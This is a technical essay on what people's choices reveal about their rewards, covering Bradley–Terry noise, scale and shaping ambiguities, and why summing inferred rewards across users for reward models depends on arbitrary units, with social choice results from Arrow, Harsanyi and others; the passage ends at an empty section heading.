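Xing illustrates this with an experiment in which the researchers set the true gap. Twenty-five participants made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, trying to pick the one closer to a target angle. When one bar was better by one level, the log-odds of a correct choice were 0.45 for one participant and 2.70 for another, or success rates of 61 and 94 per cent. If we fitted each participant's choices with T set to 1, we would conclude that the same gap was six times as large for the second participant as for the first. Picking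 the right bar isn't a preference, and some of the difference probably comes from eyesight. But we can't tell from the choices alone whether a person with log-odds of 0.45 sees a small gap clearly or a large one poorly.

### Noiseless choices, noisy choices and gambles

How much we learn about a person's rewards depends on the kind of choices we observe. Here is what each kind would reveal about Ann, whose rewards are 5, 3, 0 and 0.

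| What the researcher observes | What it determines | For Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Choices without noise | The order of the options | A is better than B, and B is better than C and D, which are equal |
| Noisy choices that follow the Bradley–Terry formula | Differences, in units of her noise | A is 2 above B, and B is 3 above C |
| Choices between gambles | Rewards up to scale and offset | B is as good as a gamble with a 3/5 chance of A and a 2/5 chance of C |

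As with observed actions, we can infer from Ann's mistakes how close two plans are in value to her, so we learn more from her choices if she sometimes errs than if she is perfectly consistent.

However, this information depends on how the noise is distributed. In an older model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the errors follow a normal distribution. Ann picks A over B 88 per cent of the time and B over D 95 per cent of the time. Her gain from D to B is 1.5 times her gain from B to A under the Bradley–Terry model, but 1.4 times under Thurstone's. She should pick A over D 99.3 per cent of the time under Bradley–Terry and 99.8 per cent under Thurstone, so it would take something like a thousand repeated choices to see which model is right.

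Ann's noisy choices and her choices between gambles can also imply different rewards. The last row of the table assumes that she values a gamble at the average of the rewards inferred from her noisy choices. If she dislikes risk, she might want a 4/5 chance of A before giving up B. On a scale where C is 0 and A is 1, B is then worth 0.8 based on her gambles and 0.6 based on her noisy choices. These numbers need not match, because the first depends on how she trades off risks and the second on how reliably she tells the plans apart.

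### Comparing courses of events

Skalse and colleagues prove what such choices determine when the options are courses of events. They assume that a person's noisy choices depend on returns according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and that the researcher knows T and the exact probability of every choice.

Suppose first that the person can compare stretches of any length, starting anywhere. The choices then determine the reward of every step that can occur, with no free offset and no shaping, because a stretch may have length zero and an empty stretch has return 0. If the man in the kitchen prefers an evening of washing up to an empty stretch 12 per cent of the time, and T is 1, washing up has reward −2. But it is hard to say what he would imagine when considering an empty stretch, and in practice researchers don't ask about it.

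If he compares only complete courses of events that begin in a possible starting state, his choices again leave some shaping undetermined. The potential Φ must then be the same in every starting state, so that it lowers all returns by the same amount. If it lowered returns more for evenings that begin with a dirty kitchen than for those that begin with a clean one, his comparisons between the two would reveal it. His choices also don't determine the rewards for steps he can never reach.

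These comparisons resolve an ambiguity that remains when we watch someone act. The job applicant's decision to apply revealed only the average of her rewards for success and failure, but we can learn the difference between those rewards by asking her to compare getting the job with not getting it.

When choices are noiseless, how much they determine about the rewards depends on the environment. Suppose a person can do a task once or several times in a row, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Doing task X twice returns 1.9 times its reward. If she prefers that to doing task Y once, then Y's reward is less than 1.9 times X's, and comparing longer sequences narrows the range further. In some environments, noiseless comparisons of stretches of behavior determine the reward of each possible step up to a positive scale factor, but in others they determine only the order of the rewards and which of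 them are positive, negative or zero.

When outcomes depend on chance, knowing only the order is not enough to find the best policy, just as we could not tell from a ranking of drinks which gamble has the higher expected utility. Skalse and colleagues therefore list noiseless comparisons as an exception to the rule that most kinds of data are enough to compute an optimal policy in a fixed environment. Noisy comparisons are enough. A wrong guess about T doesn't change which policy is best, because it multiplies all the rewards by the same number.

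### How the fitting procedure sets the scale

So far we have assumed that data is unlimited and that fitting with T = 1 expresses rewards exactly in units of choice noise. With a limited number of choices, the fitted scale also depends on the fitting method.

Suppose Ann picks A over B on 20 occasions out of 20. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the rewards for A and B grows, so no finite gap minimises it. The same happens with many options whenever some set of rewards ranks the chosen option above the rejected one in every recorded choice, because each doubling of those rewards lowers the loss further. Statisticians call such data separable. Reward models for language models are especially likely to have this problem, since a large network has many parameters and may see each pair of answers only once.

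In practice the scale stays finite because developers stop training at some point or add a penalty for large values. Suppose a single gap d starts at 0 and a computer adjusts it in small steps to reduce the loss on one unanimous pair. After an amount of training t (the number of steps times their size), d satisfies d + e^d = t + 1. The gap is about 2.2 at t = 10, 4.6 at t = 100 and 6.9 at t = 1,000. The choices are the same in all three cases, and the gap triples because training lasted longer.

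Penalties, which statisticians call regularisation, have a similar effect. A common one comes from a prior, an assumption about which rewards are plausible before we see any data. Suppose we assume that the gap between A and B has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and report the most probable gap given the choices. If Ann picks A in 22 choices out of 25, we get 1.5. If she picks it in 2,200 out of 2,500, we get 2.0. She picks A 88 per cent of the time in both cases, but the prior has more influence when the sample is smaller. Jayasinghe and colleagues let the data help to set the prior's spread, and report that pulling the scores together gives better estimates when comparisons are few. That is sensible for ranking essays, but if we had 25 choices from Ann and 2,500 from Ben, the prior would shrink her rewards more than his only because we had fewer of her choices.

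### When the formula is wrong

The Bradley–Terry model also requires a person's log-odds to add up, so if they are 2 for A over B and 3 for B over C, they must be 5 for A over C. More generally, Xing states that some set of rewards exactly reproduces the choice probabilities if and only if the log-odds sum to 0 around every loop of comparisons, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

Xing argues that people will often break this condition because some differences are harder to notice than others. An answer with a subtle factual error may look as good as a correct one, while people quickly reject a badly formatted answer. In Xing's model, the log-odds for a pair equal the true reward gap times an attention factor. If the factor is the same for every pair, it acts as an ordinary β, but if it varies between pairs, the log-odds around a loop generally no longer sum to zero.

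Xing gives an example with three options, best, middle and worst, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. The attention factors are 0.4 for best against middle, 2 for middle against worst, and 0.2 for best against worst. If the researcher shows each pair equally often, the results are as follows.

| Pair | True gap | Person picks the better one | Fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against middle | 1 | 60% | 47% |
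| Middle against worst | 1 | 88% | 75% |
| Best against worst | 2 | 60% | 73% |

The person picks the better option more often than not in every pair, but the fitted rewards are 0.98 for the best option, 1.11 for the middle and 0 for the worst. The model ranks the middle option first because the person picks it over the worst one so often.

The choice of pairs matters too. Pukdee and colleagues prove that minimising the usual loss brings the predicted choice probabilities as close as possible to the true ones on average, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. Closeness here is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The weights make no difference if the model fits exactly, but otherwise changing them can change the ranking. In Xing's example, a researcher who never showed the middle option against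 the worst would infer a reward of 0.4 for the best option and 0 for the other two.

Comparisons can fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly without reflecting noise in anyone's choices. Some developers produce comparisons without asking people to choose, by labeling a strong language model's answers "preferred" and a weak model's answers "rejected". If the two models write independently of each other, the formula fits exactly, and an answer's reward is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the strong model is to write it than the weak one. An answer that is 20 times more likely gets a reward of about 3. The unit of reward here depends on how different the two models are.

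Xing proves that choices alone can't separate reward from attention, even with a more flexible model. If attention may vary freely between pairs, any rewards that put every compared pair in the right order fit the data, because we can choose an attention factor for each pair that matches the observed choice frequencies. We then learn only the order, as with noiseless choices. If the person also has a habit such as favouring short answers, the fitted rewards can include its effect without any sign of a poor fit.

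Xing tested whether loops fail to add up in real data, using 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores can represent made up 4.2 per cent of their total size (a weighted sum of squares), against an average of 2.5 per cent in simulations where the Bradley–Terry model was true. A gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The misfit is small, however, and it weakens if ties count as half a win. The votes also come from many people with different requests, and pooling them can make loops fail to add up even if each person is consistent.

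Other measurements could help distinguish a small gap from one the person failed to notice. In the experiment with the tilted bars, participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. The response time revealed a little about the size of the gap, compared with almost nothing from a single choice. Xing notes that platforms where people compare answers typically record how long each decision takes and could release those times, but cautions that the task tested perception and that difficulty itself affects response times.

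### Weights that sum to one

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, separate a person's reward from their temperature by restricting the reward. They assume that the person cares about a known list of qualities, such as accuracy and brevity, and that a program can score each answer on each quality. The person's reward is a weighted sum of these scores. Multiplying all the weights and the temperature by the same number still leaves the choices unchanged, so Shen and colleagues also require the weights to be at least 0 and to add up to 1.

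Suppose Ann's choices give ratios of weight to temperature of 3 for accuracy and 1 for brevity. The ratios sum to 4 and the weights must sum to 1, so her temperature is 1/4 and her weights are 3/4 and 1/4. If Ben's ratios are 0.6 and 0.2, he has the same weights but a temperature of 1.25. Working out the weights requires enough variation in the answers being compared. If the difference in accuracy between two answers always equalled the difference in brevity, nobody could work out the two weights separately. Shen and colleagues also prove that their estimates converge as choices accumulate, provided that the average loss has a minimum at finite values, which rules out separable data.

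To personalise a language model, they train one version of it to do well on each quality, then average the versions using the person's weights. They tested this on radiology reports, image captions and short stories, mostly with other language models simulating people with particular tastes. After 100 choices from each simulated person, the personalised model beat an equal-weight average in 92 per cent of decided comparisons on radiology reports, 77 per cent on captions and 64 per cent on stories.

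The weights are useful here because they describe how one person trades accuracy against brevity, which does not depend on the scale of the rewards. The weights do depend on how the researcher scales each quality. Shen and colleagues divide each score by its standard deviation across a sample of answers, so a different sample would give different weights. The restriction also gives everyone the same total weight. If Ann came to care twice as much about both accuracy and brevity while her choice noise stayed the same, her weights would still be 3/4 and 1/4, but her estimated temperature would fall from 1/4 to 1/8.

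## Why the sum of inferred rewards depends on arbitrary units

The obvious way to find the best plan for Ann and Ben together is to add their rewards. The totals are 5 for plan A, 3.9 for B, 2 for C and 0.8 for D, so plan A ranks first. Researchers who train language models on many users' choices often aim for such a total. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) justifies this aim with the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that a group meeting certain conditions of rationality and equal treatment must rank options by the sum of its members' utilities.

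But if we multiply Ben's rewards and his temperature by 4, the model predicts exactly the same choices from him, and the totals become 5, 6.6, 8 and 3.2. Now C comes first. The general argument has three premises:

1. Even unlimited data fix each person's rewards only up to certain transformations.
2. We can apply these transformations to one person's rewards without applying them to anyone else's.
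3. Some of them change which option has the highest total.

If all three are true, the data do not determine which option has the highest total.

None of the kinds of data considered so far determines the scale of a reward. In the cases where the scale was fixed, the researcher supplied it: some theorems assumed that the observer already knew the temperature, and Shen and colleagues required each person's weights to add up to 1.

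We can rescale Ben's rewards without rescaling Ann's unless we assume something that ties the two scales together. Their choices don't tie them together, because changing Ben's scale alters no prediction about Ann. If their rewards shared a unit, any change of unit would multiply both columns by the same number, and the plan with the highest total would stay the same. *The Sign Estimator* relies on this when it aims to recover the average of users' utilities only up to a positive factor, since that factor multiplies every option's average equally. But the average itself already presupposes that the users' utilities are in one unit. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) defines comparability as having such a unit, and reports that converting everyone's utility into money at the same reference prices does not always provide one.

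Whether the winner changes depends on the transformation.

### Offsets

Adding 10 to all of Ann's rewards raises each of the four totals by 10, so their ranking stays the same. Adding a different constant to each person's rewards also leaves the ranking unchanged, however many people there are, as long as every total includes the same people.

Suppose a fifth plan, E, brings a lodger, Cara, into the household. E is worth 2 to Ann and 1 to Ben, and the researcher counts Cara only if she moves in. The total for E is then 3 plus Cara's reward, so E beats A if her reward is above 2. But Cara's choices fix only the differences between her rewards, so the researcher can set her reward for E to 1 or 3 without contradicting those choices. Taking the average instead of the total moves the threshold to 4.5 but doesn't remove the problem. Counting Cara under every plan removes it, because any constant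 added to her rewards then appears in every total. That works for a lodger who would otherwise live elsewhere, but not for a child who will be born only if the household chooses one particular plan.

The number of steps also matters. If people have only compared clips of equal length, their choices don't determine what constant to add to the reward at each step, because any constant changes both clips' returns equally. As in the earlier errand example, adding a constant to Ann's reward for each minute can then make a longer plan beat a shorter one, even if Ben's rewards stay the same. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns of the same effect in rewards that language models write for other learning programs. Comparisons between clips of different lengths would determine the constant.

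### Shaping

In a task that never ends, adding c to every step is the same as potential shaping with the potential −c/(1 − γ) in every state. Shaping in general is harmless to the sum under similar conditions. If Ann and Ben have the same discount factor, the amounts that shaping adds to their rewards for a step from s to s′ come to

γ(Φ_Ann(s′) + Φ_Ben(s′)) − (Φ_Ann(s) + Φ_Ben(s)).

The summed reward is again shaped, this time by the sum of the two potentials. Every plan that starts in s loses the same amount, so the ranking of those plans stays the same. The ranking may change if the plans start in different states, for example when Ann and Ben are choosing between two flats and the researcher has inferred their rewards from watching them live in each.

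It can also fail if they discount differently. Suppose Ann has the rewards from the kitchen example (−2 for washing up, 1 for resting in a clean kitchen, 0 for resting in a dirty one) and a discount factor of 0.9. Ben has a discount factor of 0.5 and doesn't care about the kitchen, so his rewards are all 0. Starting from a dirty kitchen, washing up once and then resting forever gives Ann a discounted return of 7 and Ben a return of 0.

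An observer of Ben's behaviour might equally well infer a shaped reward function whose potential is 10 for a clean kitchen and 0 for a dirty one. Washing up then has reward 0.5 × 10 = 5, and each evening of rest in a clean kitchen has reward 0.5 × 10 − 10 = −5. These cancel out at Ben's own discount factor of 0.5, since 5 − 5 × (0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0. But suppose an engineer adds the two reward functions step by step and has a household robot maximise the result with a discount factor of 0.9. Ben's part then contributes 5 − 5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −40, which brings the total to −33. The robot leaves the kitchen dirty, although Ann wants it clean and Ben doesn't mind.

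The engineer can avoid this by discounting each person's rewards at that person's own rate and adding the returns. Shaping then lowers all totals from a given state equally, but a group that decides this way may not stick to its plans. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example with two objectives inside one agent. A day of play has reward 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work has reward 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. Always playing is worth 1 and always working is worth 3. Playing for one day and then always working is worth 3.2, and playing for two days first is worth 3.18. So the agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. The next day it has the same options with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst of the four plans.

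Today, the agent counts tomorrow's play at half its value and tomorrow's work at nine tenths. To keep to its plan, it would have to give play a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, when it decides tomorrow. Another day of play would then lose narrowly, by 2.98 to 3. So even if somebody has settled the exchange rate between the two objectives for the first day, it has to change from day to day. Pitis proves that when discount factors may differ, no rule for combining preferences can always satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, be indifferent whenever every member is, and keep to its earlier plans. The difficulty disappears when the discount factors are equal. When they differ, Pitis proposes enlarging the state to record what the agent needs to remember, which adds one parameter per objective.

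Shaping can also change which action looks better when we add up only the first few steps of a longer task. The potential of the last state doesn't cancel out, and, as *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out, that state depends on what the agent did. If we count only tonight, Ann is better off resting, with a reward of 0 against −2 for washing up. If we shape her rewards with a potential of 10 for a clean kitchen, washing up has a reward of 7 and becomes the better choice.

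An engineer who added the shaping herself can set the potential of the last state to zero, a remedy that *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) credits to Grzes, but a researcher who inferred the rewards from behaviour can't, because she doesn't know the potential. She is safer adding up returns over the same period she assumed when inferring the rewards.

### Scale

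Even with a fixed group, a fixed length and equal discount factors, rescaling one person's rewards can change which option has the highest sum. For example, we can multiply Ben's rewards by k and leave Ann's as they are.

| Plan | Total | k = 1 | k = 2.5 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 3 + 0.9k | 3.9 | 5.25 | 6.6 |
| C | 2k | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| D | 0.8k | 0.8 | 2 | 3.2 |

A beats B when 5 > 3 + 0.9k, which means k is below 2.22. B beats C when 3 + 0.9k > 2k, which means k is below 2.73. So A wins if k is below 2.22, B wins if k is between 2.22 and 2.73, and C wins if k is above 2.73. D never wins, because both Ann and Ben prefer B.

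If their true rewards share a unit, k is Ben's temperature divided by Ann's. We have no measurement of that ratio. For comparison, two participants in Xing's experiment with tilted bars differed by a factor of six in how steadily they responded to the same gap, and a factor of six would take us from A to C.

Adding the two columns as they are still chooses a scale, because it sets k to 1. *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons* gives an example, and in the discussion below the post its author remarks that "there's no such thing as an unweighted sum". In the example, one person's utilities for the outcomes X, Y and Z are 0, 1 and 3. The other reports 0, 2,000 and 1,000, so Y has the highest total, 2,001 against 1,003 for Z. The first person complains that the other has inflated his numbers and should have reported 0, 2 and 1, which would put Z ahead by 4 to 3.

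Rescaling each person's rewards is the same as giving each person a positive weight, so an option can win under some choice of scales exactly if it maximises some positively weighted sum. Among the four plans, A, B and C can win. An option that is second-best for everyone can't always win. If B were worth 2 to Ann instead of 3, its total would be 2 + 0.9k, which beats A only for k above 3.33 and C only for k below 1.82. No k would let B beat both, although no other plan would be better for both people. If we read the rewards as utilities, though, a coin flip between A and C would be better for both, worth 2.5 to Ann and 1 to Ben, against 2 and 0.9 for B. For any finite list of options, an option can win exactly when no gamble among the options is better for someone and worse for nobody.

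A plan has the highest total under every choice of scales only if it is a favourite of everyone. If Ben prefers another plan, multiplying his rewards by a large enough k puts that plan ahead. So the data alone determine which plan has the highest total only when everyone agrees on a best plan, and in that case the total isn't needed to choose it.

A rough estimate of the scale can be enough. If A were worth 50 to Ann instead of 5, it would win for every k below 25. A researcher with good reason to think that Ben's temperature is less than 25 times Ann's could then choose A with some confidence. With the original numbers, a researcher who thinks that k is between 1 and 4 can rule out only D.

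The same problem arises with one person if we are unsure what she wants. Several reward functions may fit Ann's data, and we might average them, weighted by probability. Suppose there are three outcomes, bad, middling and good, and we think her gain from bad to good is equally likely to be 2 or 10 times her gain from bad to middling. Should we give her the middling outcome, or a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of the good one and an 80 per cent chance of the bad one?

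If we set bad to 0 and middling to 1, good is worth 2 or 10. The gamble is then worth 0.4 or 2, an average of 1.2, which beats the middling outcome's 1. But if we set bad to 0 and good to 1, middling is worth 0.5 or 0.1, an average of 0.3, which beats the gamble's 0.2. The example comes from *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons*, which concludes that anyone uncertain about their own preferences also needs to know how to add utility functions.

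### When the observer knows only the best action

An optimal policy leaves much more than the scale of the rewards undetermined. Suppose a researcher sees only that Ann always picks A and Ben always picks C. Rewards for plans A, B, C and D of 5, 0, 0 and 4.9 for Ann and 0, 0, 2 and 1.9 for Ben fit these observations. The total for D is then 6.8, more than for any other plan, although in fact both prefer B to D. The researcher therefore cannot rule out any of the four plans as the one with the highest total.

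She might also infer that Ben has no preferences, since the all-zero reward function fits any optimal policy. If an algorithm returns that function for Ben, he adds nothing to the total and A wins, whatever he wants. Rescaling his reward does not change this, because any multiple of zero is zero.

According to *Learning from humans*, The Gradient's introduction to inverse reinforcement learning, Ng and Russell deal with this by looking for a reward function that clearly separates the observed policy from the others. But doubling all the rewards doubles the separation, so a method that maximizes the separation must also limit the size of the rewards. That limit determines the person's scale. Ben's rewards would be as large as the limit allows, whether he cares a great deal about the plans or hardly at all.

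### A published rule for combining personal reward models

Developers usually fit one reward model to everyone's choices together. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such a model can behave like a hidden social welfare function, meaning a rule that weighs people's interests against each other without anyone having chosen it. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, make the rule explicit. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers.) They estimate a reward function for each of N people and combine the rewards r₁, …, r_N that an answer gets from them into

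(1/α) log[(1/N)(exp(αr₁) + … + exp(αr_N))].

α controls how much the rule favours those who do badly. At α = 0, the plain average replaces the formula and ranks options the same way the sum does. As α falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest reward, and as α grows, it approaches the highest.

Park and colleagues assume that the probability that a person prefers one option to another is a function F of the difference between that person's rewards for the two, and that F is the same for everyone. If F is the logistic function, this is the Bradley–Terry model with a temperature of 1 for each person. They would therefore average Ann's and Ben's columns unchanged and pick A. They also assume that everyone's rewards lie between the same two limits, but this wouldn't fix the scale without the shared F. If we multiply Ben's rewards by 2.5, they run from 0 to 5, as Ann's do,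 and B wins.

Park and colleagues also take a common scale for granted in the conditions from which they derive the rule. One condition, symmetry, requires that it not matter who gets which reward, which is reasonable only if a reward of 3 means the same for Ann as for Ben. They contrast their work with a paper by Zhong and others, whose rules must give the same ranking when all rewards are multiplied by the same positive number. This condition doesn't ensure that the ranking stays the same when only Ben's rewards are rescaled.

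Another condition is that adding constants to the rewards must not change the ranking. Park and colleagues allow a different constant for each person, but only the average satisfies that version. If we rank plans by their lowest reward, B comes first, with 0.9 against 0 for each of the others. If we add 4 to all of Ben's rewards, A comes first, with 4 against 3 for B. So when α is not 0, the ranking depends on the free offsets as well as the scales.

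Offsets also matter when Park and colleagues compare two ways of combining people's views, averaging their rewards by the formula above or pooling the probabilities with which they would pick each option. They claim that the two agree if everyone's rewards have a common lower bound, but their proof also treats the sum of exp(reward) over all options as the same for everyone. Ann's and Ben's lowest rewards are both 0, yet this sum is about 170 for her and 13 for him. We would have to add 2.6 to all of Ben's rewards to make the sums equal, and we can't tell from his choices whether we should. The problem disappears at α = 0, where the constants cancel out.

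Their experiments don't test the assumption of a common scale. They fitted personal models to five workers' comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts (5,373 per worker), and the best of these models predicted workers' choices better than a single shared model did. Multiplying one worker's rewards by 100 would not change how well the model predicts that worker's choices. They tried the rule for combining rewards on three qualities of a summary (accuracy, coverage and coherence) instead of on different people, and reported sample outputs for five values of α.

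Park and colleagues consider that people may exaggerate to get their way. Suppose one person would pick the first of two answers 60 per cent of the time, everyone else would pick it 20 per cent of the time, and the rule pools these probabilities by taking the lowest for each answer and rescaling them to add up to 1. The first answer then gets a probability of one third. If the first person claims he would pick it 87 per cent of the time, it gets about 60 per cent, which is what he wanted. Ben could also get his way by exaggerating under a plain sum. He picks C over B 75 per cent of the time. If he made all his choices more consistently, so that he picked C over B a little more than 95 per cent of the time, the researcher would infer rewards more than 2.73 times as large, and C would win.

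To discourage this, Park and colleagues propose charging each person for the effect of their report on everyone else. They measure the effect by how far the pooled probabilities move from those that the others reported. They also assume that a person's utility is minus this distance minus the charge, so a given distance is worth the same amount of money to everyone. This assumption puts people on a common scale, with money as the unit.

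## What social choice theory requires of a sum

Economists argued about common units like the one Park and colleagues assume long before anyone trained a reward model. Their results come from social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one ranking for the group. The rules we can use to build that ranking depend on what we know about how one person's utility compares with another's.

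### Classes of information about utility

D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, imagine a planner who has a utility function for every person and wants a rule that turns any such list of functions into a ranking of the options. To represent what the planner knows, they require the rule to give the same ranking for any two lists that differ only by transformations the planner can't rule out. So the more transformations the planner can't rule out, the less information the rule can use.

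In the table, uᵢ is the utility of person i, a is a positive scale, b is an offset, and φ is any function that keeps numbers in the same order. A subscript i on a, b or φ means that it can differ from person to person.

| Information | Permitted change to uᵢ | A claim that becomes meaningful |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, not comparable | φᵢ(uᵢ) | Ann prefers A to B |
| Cardinal, not comparable | aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ | Ann gains less from B to A than from C to B |
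| Cardinal, comparable units | auᵢ + bᵢ | Ann gains more from D to B than Ben does |
| Ordinal, comparable levels | φ(uᵢ) | Ann is better off than Ben under B |
| Cardinal, fully comparable | auᵢ + b | Both of the previous two |

Rewards inferred separately from Ann's and Ben's noisy choices, or from their choices between gambles, belong in the second row. If the choices involve neither noise nor gambles, the rewards belong in the first row. Setting the temperature to 1 for both people doesn't by itself move the rewards to the third row.

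Comparing utility levels doesn't let us compare gains. Suppose Ann's utility rises from 3 to 5 and Ben's from 0 to 2. Squaring all the numbers preserves every comparison of levels, but the two gains, which were equal, become 16 and 4.

D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that agreeing on a common zero, for example by giving everyone's present situation a utility of 0, does not help if we may still rescale each person's utilities separately and add the same constant to everyone's. Suppose we divide Ann's utilities by 3, add 1 to both Ann's and Ben's, multiply Ann's by 3, and subtract 1 from both. Each step is allowed, but together they add 2 to Ann's utilities and leave Ben's unchanged, so the zeros no longer match.

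### Arrow's theorem with cardinal utilities

Kenneth Arrow published his impossibility theorem in 1951. It concerns the first row of the table, where we know only how each person ranks the options. D'Aspremont and Gevers state it for a rule that must handle at least three options and any list of utility functions, and that meets two conditions:

- **Strong Pareto:** if everyone is indifferent between two options, they tie. If one option is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, it ranks higher.
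- **Independence:** the ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two.

The only rules that satisfy both conditions are dictatorships, in which one particular person's preferences prevail whatever everyone else wants.

Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that moving to the second row doesn't avoid Arrow's theorem. Under independence, the rule can rank plans A and C using only Ann's utilities of 5 and 0 and Ben's of 0 and 2. By changing Ann's scale and offset, we can turn 5 and 0 into any two numbers in the same order, such as 1 and 0, or 1,000 and 999. The rule can therefore use only the fact that Ann prefers A and Ben prefers C. Comparing the sizes of one person's gains takes at least three utilities, and independence allows only two. The rule has to treat cardinal utilities as rankings, so the theorem still applies.

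D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that strong Pareto and independence together make the names of the options irrelevant. With only two people, Ann and Ben, the rule must then settle every disagreement in the same way: Ann always wins, Ben always wins, or the two options always tie. Suppose the options always tie, and Ann ranks A above B above D while Ben ranks B above D above A. Then A ties with both B and D, so B and D must tie. But Ann and Ben both prefer B to D, so a tie breaks strong Pareto. Either Ann or Ben is therefore a dictator.

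Adding the fitted rewards doesn't make anyone a dictator. It avoids Arrow's theorem by breaking the condition on information, since rescaling Ben's rewards can change how the sum ranks the plans, although the data support both scales equally well. Rules that first rescale each person's rewards by their own range meet that condition but break independence, because the range depends on options other than the two being compared. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) argue in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that the most promising way out of Arrow's result is to use richer information, including comparisons between people.

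### What follows from comparable units

In the third row of the table, everyone's utility has the same unit. D'Aspremont and Gevers add anonymity, the condition that the ranking must stay the same if people swap utility functions. They prove that the sum of utilities is then the only rule that satisfies strong Pareto and independence.

Their proof, adapted from a result by the mathematician John Milnor, works by cancelling. Suppose one plan gives Ann 5 and Ben 1, and another gives Ann 2 and Ben 4. Anonymity, together with the other two conditions, lets us reorder the numbers within a plan, so we can write the plans as (1, 5) and (2, 4). Because offsets don't affect the ranking, we can subtract 1 from the first number in both plans and 4 from the second, leaving (0, 1) and (1, 0). Reordering one of these makes them identical, so the two plans tie. A plan that gives Ann 6 and Ben 1 is better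 than the first plan by strong Pareto, so it is better than the second plan too. The same steps work for any number of people.

Anonymity is the condition that gives everyone the same weight, since a rule that counted Ann's gains twice would satisfy all the others. But anonymity doesn't supply the common unit, because swapping Ann's 5 and Ben's 2 treats them equally only if both numbers are already in the same unit. The theorem supports adding utilities once we have a common unit, but it doesn't show how to find one.

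For the case where we can compare levels but not units, D'Aspremont and Gevers keep strong Pareto, independence and anonymity. They also require that people who are indifferent between all the options not affect the ranking, and they exclude the rule that always favours the best-off person. Only leximin meets these conditions. It ranks options by how well off the worst-off person is and breaks ties by looking at the next worst-off. Leximin would choose B if the levels in Ann's and Ben's columns were comparable, while the sum would choose A if the units were.

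In *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*, Maskin calls it "somewhat arbitrary" to assume that we can compare people's gains but not who is better off, and he derives the sum under full comparability instead. He keeps anonymity, strong Pareto and independence, again requires that indifferent people have no influence, and adds continuity, which means that tiny changes in utility can't cause sudden jumps in the ranking. These conditions imply that the group ranks options by adding up g(uᵢ) for some increasing function g, the same for everyone. For example, g could be a square root, which would give more weight to gains for people who are badly off.

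Full comparability rules out adding up a curved function of each person's utility, such as the square root. With square roots, utilities of 1 and 0 tie with utilities of 0.25 and 0.25, since both totals are 1. If we add 1 to everyone's utility, the totals become 2.41 and 2.24, so the tie disappears, although we have only moved the common zero. Maskin proves that only a straight-line function keeps the ranking the same for every choice of common scale and zero. He acknowledges that this requirement would be too strict if some level of utility had special significance, such as a point below which a life is miserable.

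### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

John Harsanyi reached a sum by another route in 1955, without assuming that utilities are comparable. He considered people who choose between gambles and a group, or an observer acting for it, that also ranks the gambles. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, state his premises as follows:

1. Each person's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
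2. The group's preferences satisfy them too.
3. The group's preferences satisfy strong Pareto, applied to gambles.
4. For each person, there are two gambles between which that person has a preference and everyone else is indifferent.

Let U₁, …, Uₙ be any utility functions that represent the people's preferences between gambles, and let W be one that represents the group's. Then there are unique positive weights w₁, …, wₙ and a constant c such that

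W = w₁U₁ + … + wₙUₙ + c.

To see why, suppose for now that Ann's and Ben's rewards are also their utilities for gambles. A coin flip between A and C then gives Ann an expected utility of 2.5 and Ben one of 1. If another gamble gives them the same expected utilities, both are indifferent between the two, so the group must be too. The group's value for a gamble therefore depends only on Ann's and Ben's expected utilities. By the second premise, the group must also value the coin flip at the average of its values for A and C. A function of two expected utilities that averages in this way whenever we mix gambles is a weighted sum plus a constant.

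Harsanyi's theorem doesn't contradict Arrow's, because it concerns one fixed set of preferences and the group's own ranking is one of its inputs. It doesn't require the group to treat different sets of preferences consistently.

A change in the units of one person's utility can be offset by a change in that person's weight. A household that maximises Ann's utility plus 2.5 times Ben's chooses B, as in the earlier table of totals. If we multiply Ben's utilities by 4 and reduce his weight to 0.625, the household's choices stay the same. But a household that gave his original utilities a weight of 1 would choose A, one that gave them a weight of 4 would choose C, and both would satisfy every premise of the theorem. The theorem shows that the household's ranking has the form of a weighted sum, but it doesn't determine which weights the household should use.

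We could make every weight equal to 1 by rescaling each person's utility function. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, points out that the unweighted formula holds only for suitably chosen utility functions, and that the sum of utilities derived from each person separately is "not even well-defined".

Some economists reply that the group's choices reveal how it compares its members' utilities. If the household is indifferent between A and C, its weights must satisfy 5w(Ann) = 2w(Ben), so it counts one of Ben's units as much as 2.5 of Ann's. Karni and Weymark object that the weights depend on which utility functions we chose to represent the two people, and that we need a separate argument for choosing them. They rescale everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, a choice they make by normative judgement.

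### Are utilities from gambles a measure of welfare?

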